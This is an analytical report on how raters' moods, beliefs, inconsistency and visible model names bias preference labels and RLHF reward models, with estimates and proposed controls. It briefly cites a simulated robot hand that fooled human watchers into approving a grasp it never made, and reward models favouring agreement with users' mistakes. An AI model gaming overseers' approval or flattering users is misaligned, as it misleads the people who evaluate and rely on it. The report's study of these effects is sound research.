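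The relationships were much weaker for other posts. People with traditional values found swearing somewhat more offensive (r = 0.252). People with more racist beliefs rated posts in African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, as very slightly more racist (r = 0.089). A second study of 173 annotators and 571 posts again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

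Some of the variation in single ratings comes from leniency, which would cancel in a comparison. But leniency can't explain why the same people rated one kind of post lower and another higher. Their attitudes seem to have shifted their ratings of the two kinds in opposite directions, and a similar shift could affect preference labels. For example, a rater who sees nothing wrong with a demeaning joke is more likely to choose the reply that tells it over the reply that declines.

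Such attitudes may carry over into systems trained on the labels. Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial system that rates comments for toxicity. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe this part of their work as a pilot.

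Evidence about political beliefs is less direct. In a study reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, they rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This shows that people perceive a slant, but not that it determines which of two answers they prefer. A conservative may choose the answer that seems less slanted or the one that is better written.

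### Telling mistakes from values

A developer who wanted to correct raters' mistakes without removing their values could start with the categories that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use. These categories separate claims that evidence has refuted from claims that are contested, rest on religion or values, or concern a personal experience that nobody else can check. The developer would have reason to suspect a mistake if raters preferred a reply that endorses a refuted claim about vaccines, but not if they preferred one that respects a user's religious diet.

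Many beliefs are hard to classify as either factual claims or values. The scale of racist beliefs that Sap and colleagues used combines resentment with denial of racial inequality, and evidence can contradict only the denial. They also found that people who thought offensive speech shouldn't be censored rated anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.467). A person can consistently defend the right to publish a post and still call it racist, so either this value affected how people described the posts, or the people who held it tended to have other beliefs that did.

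*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a way to preserve raters' values while correcting for their mistaken beliefs about what an AI did. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball moved in front of it instead. People watching on a screen thought it had grasped the ball, and approved. The paper proposes that a developer who knew what these people believed could treat their approval as approval of a real grasp, not of the hand's actual movement.

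Applied to preference labels, the method would treat a vote for a herbal remedy as a vote for whatever helps the patient, if the rater chose it because they thought it worked. But it is difficult to find out what the rater believed. The paper shows that the developer's model of those beliefs can be more general than the truth, as long as it includes the truth as a possibility, but this still requires information that a choice between two texts doesn't provide. One rater may choose the herbal reply because they falsely believe the remedy works, and another may leave the same label because the user asked for herbal options and has a right to them.

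## How stable preference labels prove when checked

Asking a rater to judge the same pair twice helps separate passing influences from lasting ones, although it doesn't show what those influences are. A rater who prefers the herbal reply because of a lasting belief will probably choose it again a week later, but one who chose it because of a bad morning may not.

Suppose a rater has a chance p of choosing response A each time, and the two occasions are independent. The chance of making the same choice twice is

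repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 50%, the rater repeats the choice half the time. If p is 80%, the rater repeats it 68% of the time, and only a rater who always makes the same choice reaches 100%.

This inconsistency limits how much a fluctuating mood can matter. Suppose a rater is cheerful half the time and gloomy half the time, and chooses A 80% of the time overall. Mood can then shift that rate by at most 40 percentage points, with A chosen every time in one mood and 60% of the time in the other. The effect could also be zero, because inattention or indecision would produce the same 68% agreement between repeated labels.

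The ceiling doesn't apply to a mood that never changes. A rater who is exhausted every working day, and always picks the shorter reply for that reason, will choose the same reply when the comparison is repeated.

### The same comparison three days later

Few preference datasets include repeated comparisons, but the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. The study was about whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model answered each question twice, once with stored personal information and once without, and the participant rated one answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

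| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the gap between clear and slight preferences could be anywhere from −7 to 37 points. Some participants who didn't repeat their choice may have called the answers about the same, so reversals may be rarer than the table suggests. But the researchers picked pairs with substantial differences, and more similar pairs might give less stable results.

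The Bradley-Terry model still predicts this pattern. If every miss was a reversal, participants had about an 85% chance of choosing their favourite when the preference was clear and 71% when it was slight. A mood strong enough to turn an even split into 65–35 would raise the 71% by 11 points but the 85% by only six or seven, so a rater's state can shift close comparisons the most.

Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on clear preferences. Anthropic's team also dropped its weakest comparisons. Excluding weak preferences probably removes some effects of mood, but it also removes real but mild preferences.

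Some inconsistency appears too quickly for a change of mood to explain it. In *PRISM-X*, participants talked to four anonymous models side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100 in the same sitting. The ranking and the ratings gave the same favourite in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, which means that people reversed about 21% of their pairwise preferences within minutes, though switching from a slider to a ranking may account for part of that.

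If participants in the three-day test were as changeable from one minute to the next as those in the other study, that alone would explain about two-thirds of their inconsistency. This only hints that mood could explain less of the inconsistency than a 68% repeat rate suggests, because the two studies used different people and tasks.

A developer could look for mood's share by recording it at both sessions. Suppose a rater chooses A with probability p₁ in one mood and p₂ in the other. Agreement between two sessions in the same mood, averaged over the two moods, exceeds agreement between sessions in different moods by

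(p₁ − p₂)²

Repeat agreement can put an upper limit on the effect of mood, but it is a poor way to detect that effect. The difference in agreement between matched and mismatched moods is the square of the effect, so even a moderate effect barely changes it. If mood moves the chance that a rater picks a given response from 72.5% to 87.5%, agreement is 69.1% when the moods match and 66.9% when they don't. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 6,700 repeated comparisons of each kind, whereas comparing the choices themselves would require only about 110 labels in each mood.

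### Agreement between different raters

Developers more often check whether two people agree. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support by chatbots, cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict and 81% when they didn't. The gap can be much wider. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which concerns AI systems that propose research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner.

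In these near-ties, a small shift in mood could also turn a judgment of "about the same" into a preference. An interface without a tie option hides them because each rater has to choose one response over the other.

Raters can disagree even when they have the same values. If two people have identical tastes and each independently chooses the same favourite 80% of the time, they agree with each other 68% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on about 63% of comparisons, which is not much lower. But nobody has measured how often each person would repeat their own choices on those same pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in preference.

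Agreement also cannot reveal a shift that raters share. Suppose tiredness makes both of these raters more likely to pick their usual favourite, raising the rate from 80% to 85%. Their agreement rises from 68% to 74.5%. If tiredness instead lowers the rate to 75%, agreement falls to 62.5%. The labels are equally biased in both cases, but a developer who judged quality by agreement would think they had improved in the first case and worsened in the second.

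### Defending a choice nobody made

Raters may not remember what they chose a few seconds earlier. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from research on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. In the original experiment, by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two faces. When the experimenters then showed them the other face, they often explained why they had chosen it, and they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

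Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of each person's choices, the page showed the response they had rejected instead. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials (95% interval 86% to 94%). The interval is probably a little too narrow because it treats the trials as independent, although each person contributed four.

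From a pair of replies about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", a participant chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised that reply's "specific and accurate information" and gave its claim about brightness as the reason for choosing it.

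Only 21% of the justifications drew on the substituted text. Another 34.5% still described the response the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of the sorting, and Wu checked the results by hand.

Some participants noticed the swap but didn't object. Eleven objected at least once, and another nine described the swap only in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or preferred not to argue with the people paying them. The page showed one response alone, while many professional labelling tools keep both on the screen, so working raters might notice more often.

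The experiment shows that people's memory of these choices, or their commitment to them, is weak. It doesn't show that the choices were bad or that mood had altered them, because Wu changed what people saw after they had chosen, and someone can pick the better reply for a good reason and forget it immediately. The 34.5% who described their original choice evidently remembered something of it. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge a pair twice, and lists repeat judgments as future work.

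The result weakens one possible check for mood, reading the reasons raters give. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* includes a short reason with each score, but a reason that mentions accuracy doesn't rule out a bad mood as the cause, because people can supply such reasons for choices they never made. Wu also cites a 1977 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and none mentioned its position.

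In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. Choice blindness also casts some doubt on this reassuring result. General values may be steadier than single choices, but people who accept a stranger's choice as their own after a few seconds might also endorse an old statement because someone presents it as theirs. Nearly half of the participants edited their descriptions when given the chance, though most changes were small.

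Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wu suggests that many of the labels may be unstable. Another possible reason is that the original raters were asked different questions. Wu asked which response was better, while some of the original raters had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmful one, which the dataset records as rejected.

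### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether a rating reflects a preference at all before they decide how to combine it with others. They draw on Philip Converse, a political scientist who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. This suggests that many of them had no stable opinion. Jon Krosnick later argued that people without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and looked for examples in PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect":

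| Kind of response | What produces it | One person's scores for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
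| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though it may not be settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | Train on it |

Mood could most easily affect constructed preferences. A cheerful rater might find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced, while an irritable one might find it evasive. Mood could also sway answers that reflect non-attitudes, since almost anything might decide an answer with no preference behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test either effect, because PRISM doesn't record participants' moods.

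One paper examined 683 cases in which the same person had rated very similar material twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which the paper counted as inconsistent. It also reports that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar prompts. That count probably includes different replies to the same prompt, and scoring a good reply higher than a bad one isn't inconsistent.

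The prompt, the reply and the model were all identical in only 44 of the 136 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, but this is partly because the researchers used content type to help classify the cases. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so these cases don't show how often people rate identical replies consistently.

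In some of the cases, both ratings may come from a single occasion. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, after the first exchange in a conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model together and rated both. A model responding twice to "Hello" may well produce the same greeting both times. A participant might then rate one higher just to pick one, in which case a change of mood would not explain the difference.

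### Wording and judgments of harm

In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody compared two responses, so the results concern single ratings. No request appeared twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in substance. Across those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

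Two of these pairs show the difference between fluctuation and a shared shift. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but individual differences cancelled out and the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, a similar share (24%) gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The first wording alarmed people more in general, so asking more people wouldn't remove that gap.

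In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. People rated the more harmful request at least 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases. Inattention seems a more likely cause than mood, which would have to affect the ratings of two similar requests in opposite ways.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

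Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters also lean in one direction. They sorted the harm requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected if they had grouped the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the ratings varied about as much within a theme as they would in a random group, and they treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

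Raters with higher inconsistency ratios gave lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). The less consistent half of the raters averaged 13.19 points below the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency favours permissive judgments rather than adding symmetrical noise.

However, the ratio doesn't compare a rater's repeated judgments of the same request, and perfectly stable raters could produce the same correlation. Suppose there are ten harmless requests and ten about self-harm, five mild and five severe. One rater gives 0 to the harmless requests and 90 to all the self-harm requests, for a ratio of 0 and an average rating of 45. A second rater also gives 0 to the harmless requests but gives 10 to the mild self-harm requests and 90 to the severe ones, for a ratio of about 1.2 and an average rating of 25. The second rater looks inconsistent and permissive only because they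 distinguish between mild and severe requests, which Li and colleagues deliberately wrote to vary in harmfulness.

The paper's summary states that filtering out the most inconsistent raters moves average ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Both figures seem too high. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6. The detailed results list 17 requests whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half judged them, which is 11% of the 150. Another 11 changed when only the less consistent half judged them, and the 18.6% seems to count both groups.

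Even the 11% should be compared with the effect of dropping half the raters at random, which the paper doesn't report. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, on which verdicts change easily. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, more than a quarter of random 50-person samples from that group will have a majority who don't.

Filtering also changes whose values the data represent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a person's inconsistency, so the filter wouldn't obviously exclude one social group, but it would exclude many of the more permissive judges. If those people were careless, the remaining ratings are better, but if they sincerely thought the requests less harmful, a real difference in values has been treated as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a valid judgment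 but not sufficient, since a person can apply a misunderstanding consistently.

PluriHarms measures raters' values, moral views, empathy and experience of online abuse, but not their mood, so nobody can tell whether mood contributed to the difference between the two halves. The filter could also miss a steady mood. If a rater's irritation adds ten points to every rating, both variances and the ratio stay the same.

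## How large the bias in a reward model is likely to be

Estimates of how much raters' moods or expectations change a reward model's scores must combine measured effects on other judgments with guesses about how those effects carry over to comparisons. The estimates for expectations are better supported than those for mood, which depend more on the guesses than on the measurements.

### From a standardised effect to a label

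Suppose a rater compares two equally good replies, and the rater's opinion of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two opinions then has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent errors add up. If some influence raises the rater's opinion of reply A by *d* standard deviations relative to reply B, the chance that the rater chooses A is

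P(A) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ ("phi") is the cumulative bell curve. In the middle this curve has a slope of about 0.40, and 0.40/√2 is 0.28, so an even split moves by about 28 percentage points times *d*. A *d* of 0.1 turns 50% into 52.8%, and a *d* of 0.3 turns it into 58.4%. In a reward model's units, the score gap is about 1.13 times *d*, which gives 0.11 and 0.34.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and equally large, and neither assumption is quite right. The standard deviation in a published study includes differences in leniency between raters, which cancel when one rater compares two responses. If leniency accounted for half of that variance, the multiplier would be 40 instead of 28.

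Two responses from the same model may also have errors in common. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. If the effect of a rater's state grows by the same factor, the multiplier is about 39.

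A larger, opposite error probably makes the estimate too high. Most published values of *d* come from people who rated one thing at a time, so they include the shift common to both responses, which a comparison removes. The large replications of the mood experiments found a *d* of about 0.15 for life satisfaction. If that whole shift applied to only one of the two responses being compared, it would move an even split by 4.2 percentage points. If only a third of it did, the split would move by 1.4 points. No experiment has measured the proportion, and it could be zero.

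### Three cases

For ordinary moods that vary independently, the middle estimate assumes that a change in mood of one standard deviation alters a single rating by 0.15, and that a third of this effect is differential. The low estimate assumes the same effect but treats only a tenth of it as differential. The high estimate doubles the effect to 0.3, because mood may influence opinions of unfamiliar texts more than opinions of one's own life, and treats all of it as differential. These moods don't change an even split between two replies, and only narrow the gap when raters prefer one.

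**A strained state shared by a fifth of labels.** In their worked example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume that strain shifts a 50/50 choice by 15 percentage points. Under the formula, that shift requires a differential effect of 0.54, more than three times the entire effect of mood on single ratings in the replications. Months of strain may well have a stronger effect than a mood created in a laboratory, so 0.54 is possible, but it belongs at the top of the range. The middle estimate uses 0.15 and the low one 0.05. All three keep the assumption that a fifth of labels are affected, which is also a guess.

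For an expectation that all raters hold because they can see the source, the low estimate is a *d* of 0.06, the bottom of the 95% interval for unblinded assessors in clinical trials. That figure already compares treated patients with untreated ones, so it is a differential effect. The middle estimate comes from the literary experiment by Haverals and Martin, in which text labeled "human" would have won 57% of even matches. The trials' central estimate, a *d* of 0.23, gives almost the same result, a score gap of 0.26. (The standard multiplier of 1.81 would give 0.42, but it is suited to a verdict on one patient, which contains one error, while a comparison contains two.) The high estimate, 67%, comes from the rephrasing task run by Zhu and colleagues.

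This last case assumes that the names of two AI models influence raters as strongly as the words "human" and "AI", which may not be true. The largest study of blinding found no average bias, so the true effect could also be smaller than the low estimate.

| Case | Estimate | Differential effect (*d*) | Labels affected | An even split becomes | Change in score gap | Size relative to a gap of 0.85 |
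|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent moods | Low | 0.015 | All | 50% | Shrinks by under 0.001 | Under 0.1% |
| | Middle | 0.05 | All | 50% | Shrinks by under 0.001 | Under 0.1% |
| | High | 0.30 | All | 50% | Shrinks by 0.02 | 2% |
| Shared strain | Low | 0.05 | 20% | 50.3% | 0.01 | 1% |
| | Middle | 0.15 | 20% | 50.8% | 0.03 | 4% |
| | High | 0.54 | 20% | 53% | 0.12 | 14% |
| Visible source | Low | 0.06 | All | 51.7% | 0.07 | 8% |
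| | Middle | 0.25 | All | 57% | 0.28 | 33% |
| | High | 0.61 | All | 67% | 0.69 | 81% |

The last column compares each change with the score gap for a pair in which raters prefer one reply 70% of the time. Independent moods hardly matter under any of these assumptions. Shared strain would rarely overturn a preference that clear, since even the high estimate of its effect is a seventh of the gap. A visible source could cancel most of the gap in the worst case.

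These figures can also be converted into how often the reward model would score the worse reply higher. Suppose that true score gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that raters prefer one reply about 69% of the time in an average pair. Among pairs in which only one reply has the favoured style, the reward model would then misorder about 1.4% under the middle estimate for strain and about 5% under the high estimate. For a visible source, the figures are 11% and 25%.

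Even a small bonus for warmth can matter when two replies are otherwise equally good. Raters who lean slightly towards warmth choose the warm reply 53% of the time, but a reward model that has learned the 0.12 bonus scores the warm reply higher every time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports similar skews in reward models and AI judges, which preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. It traces these skews partly to the training data and concludes that standard RLHF magnifies subtle quirks in the labels.

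### Compared with the preference for longer answers

Length is a useful comparison because several teams have measured its influence on real votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added the style of each answer to the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's rankings. It divided the difference in length by the two answers' total length, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. A difference of one standard deviation on this measure was associated with a 0.249 increase in the longer answer's score, enough to raise its expected share of votes from 50% to 56%.

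Later estimates of the coefficient vary. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) reports 0.238. In *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors voted between models that AI agents had trained. The coefficient was 0.169 in one round of voting (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in the next (0.242 to 0.559).

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied a voting site run by the French government. Across 127,092 votes, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, or 0.08 in score, after controlling for formatting, vocabulary and which model had written each answer. They used the raw difference in length, so their figure isn't directly comparable with 0.249. The increase in odds was 44.6% among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones, presumably because an extra paragraph helps a two-line reply more than a two-page one.

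The size of the bias also depends on the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators compared role-played conversations, and the longer reply won only 51.05% of the time. The replies were short, and annotators had to apply detailed criteria and justify each choice.

The middle estimate for shared strain (0.03) is about a seventh of the Chatbot Arena length coefficient, and the high estimate (0.12) is about half of it. The middle estimate for a visible source (0.28) is slightly larger than the length coefficient. A developer would struggle to notice the effect of strain by tracking how much raters like length, because if tiredness lowered the coefficient by 0.03, the change would be far smaller than the difference between the two rounds of *RSI Arena*.

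The comparison is only one of size, because a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias. A longer answer may be more complete, and Zilinskas and colleagues say they can't separate the appeal of presentation from real quality with their data. When they adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better with outside tests of ability. Influences of 0.1 or 0.2 can therefore reorder closely matched models.

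Tone is a more obvious feature to examine for mood effects than length. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in LMArena's data, a score gap of 0.56. But no tone had a coefficient above 0.05 in absolute value once the analysis controlled for length, formatting and model identity. Most of that advantage therefore seems to reflect which models wrote the cheerful answers and how they formatted them. The average taste for warmth is thus small, so a mood effect of 0.03 on that taste might be comparable to it, even though 0.03 is small beside the effect of length. This comparison is rough because the units aren't identical.

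### Corrupting labels on purpose

Researchers can also corrupt labels deliberately and measure the effect on the reward model. Wu did this with Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" responses in a random share of them. Wu used two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion, trained each several times, and tested it on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

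The first thing to suffer was the score margin, the average amount by which a reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved it in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy held up much better:

| Labels swapped at random | Loss of accuracy in the smaller model (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
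| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

A developer who tracked only accuracy might not notice that a tenth of the labels had been reversed. The real error rates were also higher than the table shows, since Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong before any were reversed.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on unswapped labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, picking the top-scoring response was no better than picking one at random, as expected, because labels with half their choices reversed contain no information. More worryingly, the damaged reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased, so a developer who trusted those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

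Small losses of accuracy can accompany larger losses in the quality of a language model's writing. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters directly on 19,852 comparisons. With 10% of the labels reversed at random, the model won 45.9% of head-to-head comparisons against a version trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, it won 34.5%. A reward model, rather than a person, judged the head-to-head comparisons.

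### Why random swaps don't imitate a mood

These experiments say little about shared strain or a visible source, because random swaps favour no style. If a fraction ε ("epsilon") of labels is reversed, a reply that should win a share p of them wins

p + ε × (1 − 2p)

Reversing labels at random weakens every preference, while a consistent bonus for warmth favors the warm reply in every comparison with a plain one. If the two replies should split evenly, random reversals leave the split even whatever ε is, but a bonus of 0.12 raises the warm reply's share to 53%. If the warm reply should win 70% of the time, reversing 10% of the labels at random cuts its share to 66%, whereas the bonus alone raises it to 72.5%. If the plain reply should win 70% of the time, the same reversals also cut its share to 66%, and the bonus alone cuts it to 67.5%.

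The number of altered labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm. By the middle estimate, shared strain changes fewer than one label in a hundred, a tenth of Wu's smallest dose, but it changes them all in the same direction.

Luo and colleagues compared random and systematic label errors in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. They reversed between 10% and 40% of labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to quality. They then used standard training to estimate the direction of preference, meaning the relative weight on each feature of a response. The estimate was off by an average of 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees) with random reversals and 0.591 radians (about 34 degrees) with reversals tied to the irrelevant feature. Training on the correct labels gave an error of about 9 degrees in both designs, so the difference wasn't simply due to the second design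 being harder to learn.

The simulation also tested a method that corrects for the overall error rate. It cut the total error considerably in both designs by restoring the size of the preferences, but it left the angles at 0.383 and 0.592, because the overall error rate contains no information about the direction of the errors.

Random errors can also bias a reward model in practice. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The model seems to have relied more on length, an easy feature to learn, as the labels became less informative. Inattentive raters could therefore increase a reward model's bias toward length even if they don't prefer longer responses themselves.

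*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded ratings remained stable when the ratings contained a systematic shift and got worse when labels were random. The shift represented miscalibrated use of the rating scale, which is closer to a common shift than to a taste for one style. The result therefore doesn't contradict the simulation by Luo and colleagues, and it doesn't show that reward models are robust to raters who favour warmth.

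Ordinary disagreement with the labels is far more common than anything in the table of estimates. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels and then reversing the labels that conflicted with its predictions. These made up 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Language models improved more when trained on the revised labels than on the original ones. Not all of the reversed labels were mistakes. If people prefer a reply 75% of the time, a quarter of the labels will favor the other one. If the reward model has learned a bias that raters share, revising labels to match its predictions would make that bias more consistent.

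### Where the bias would concentrate

A rater's state should matter most when two replies are close in quality, and errors on such pairs may be especially harmful. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, this time on the pairs with either the largest or the smallest score margins. Swapping the large-margin pairs made the smaller reward model disagree with the version trained on unswapped labels on 23% of test pairs, about the same as random swaps did. Swapping the small-margin pairs raised the disagreement to 40% and reduced the model's score margin almost to zero.

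This result is surprising, because reversing the label on a pair that splits raters evenly should make no difference on average. Perhaps raters clearly preferred one response in many of the small-margin pairs, for reasons the reward model couldn't detect. Reversing all of those labels would then train the model to make a consistent error about a particular kind of text. Mood would do less damage, since it would change only a few in every hundred close choices.

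Close pairs are also where nobody can find the altered labels afterwards. Luo and colleagues calculated how well an ideal detective could tell from a single label whether it had been reversed, if half of all labels had been and the true score gap was known. The chance of a wrong verdict is

1 / (1 + exp(gap))

Someone trying to identify reversed labels would be wrong 30% of the time on pairs where raters prefer one response 70% of the time, and half the time on evenly matched pairs. To identify every reversed label among 10,000, the reward gap in each pair would have to exceed about 9.2, the point at which raters agree 9,999 times in 10,000.

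Bias is also likely to be concentrated in emotional and contested prompts. A reward model can learn to reward reassurance in a conversation about bereavement and ignore it in one about spreadsheets. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts concern distress, that rater strain affects only those, and that the average bias across the dataset is 0.03. The bias on the distressing prompts would then be 0.3, more than a third of the reward gap for a 70% preference, but the average would make it look harmless.

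Measured preferences for style vary by topic. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning on politics and government, 36% on health and 15% on education. The estimates for smaller topics have wide margins of error, so the exact order isn't reliable, and voters may have had good reasons to want clearer structure in a political answer. Shapira and colleagues found that the tendency of reward models to favour agreement with users' mistakes also varies between questions.

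### The input that matters most

When raters can see which source a response came from, the main uncertainty is whether two model names differ as much in their minds as "human" and "AI" do. Experimenters could settle that easily, and a developer could avoid the question by hiding the names.

The differential effect is the least certain input for shared strain. Using a multiplier of 40 instead of 28 changes the answer by a factor of 1.4. The share of strained labels could plausibly be between a twentieth and a half, a tenfold range, but a company could narrow that by surveying its raters. The differential effect in the table varies elevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.54, and the published evidence doesn't rule out zero or settle the effect's direction.

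Measuring the bias would take a fairly large experiment. If researchers randomly assigned raters to a strained or a neutral condition and asked them to choose between warm and plain replies of equal quality, an effect of 0.15 would shift their choices by 4.2 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that shift would require about 2,200 independent labels in each condition, and an effect of 0.05 would require about 20,000.

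Testing the finished reward model would be cheaper. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes such a test for a related bias. A model rates the same text twice, once after the user has said they like it and once after the user has said they dislike it, and the difference between the ratings is the size of the bias. A similar test with warm and plain versions of one reply would show how much warmth raises a reward model's score, but not how much of that increase came from the raters' condition.

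## Controls and how well each would work

The largest bias estimated so far comes from showing raters which model wrote a response. It is also the easiest to remove, because the developer can hide the names. Mood is harder to control, and most remedies for it are untested on preference labels.

### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Hiding a model's name from raters removes any effect of seeing it and takes almost no effort. Changing the wording of the label is a poor substitute. When Haverals and Martin told AI judges that a passage was "written by an award-winning AI", the judges still favoured the passage labelled as human about as strongly as before. In the unlabelled version of their experiment with people, they left out the word "AI" entirely, even from the instructions. Preference raters know they are judging AI output, but a developer can still keep model names, version numbers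 and launch news from them.

Raters may recognise a model by its style. Removing headings, bullet points and emoji makes that harder, but it also stops raters from judging the formatting, which the developer may want them to do. A reasonable compromise is to remove the formatting when comparing rival models and keep it when both responses come from the same model. To check whether the blinding worked, the developer can ask raters at the end of a session to guess which model wrote a few of the responses. If their guesses are no better than chance, no model gained from its own reputation, though a style could still gain if raters wrongly attributed it to a model they favour.

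Shuffling which response appears first is just as easy. In the earlier example based on the dessert experiments, a reply that deserved 70% of the labels got 68% with shuffling. The developer can recover most of the missing two points by recording the position and adding it to the Bradley-Terry model as a bonus for the favoured side. The order of the prompts also needs shuffling, separately for each rater, because the experiments with faces showed that when raters share a handful of orders, one item can strongly affect judgments of the next.

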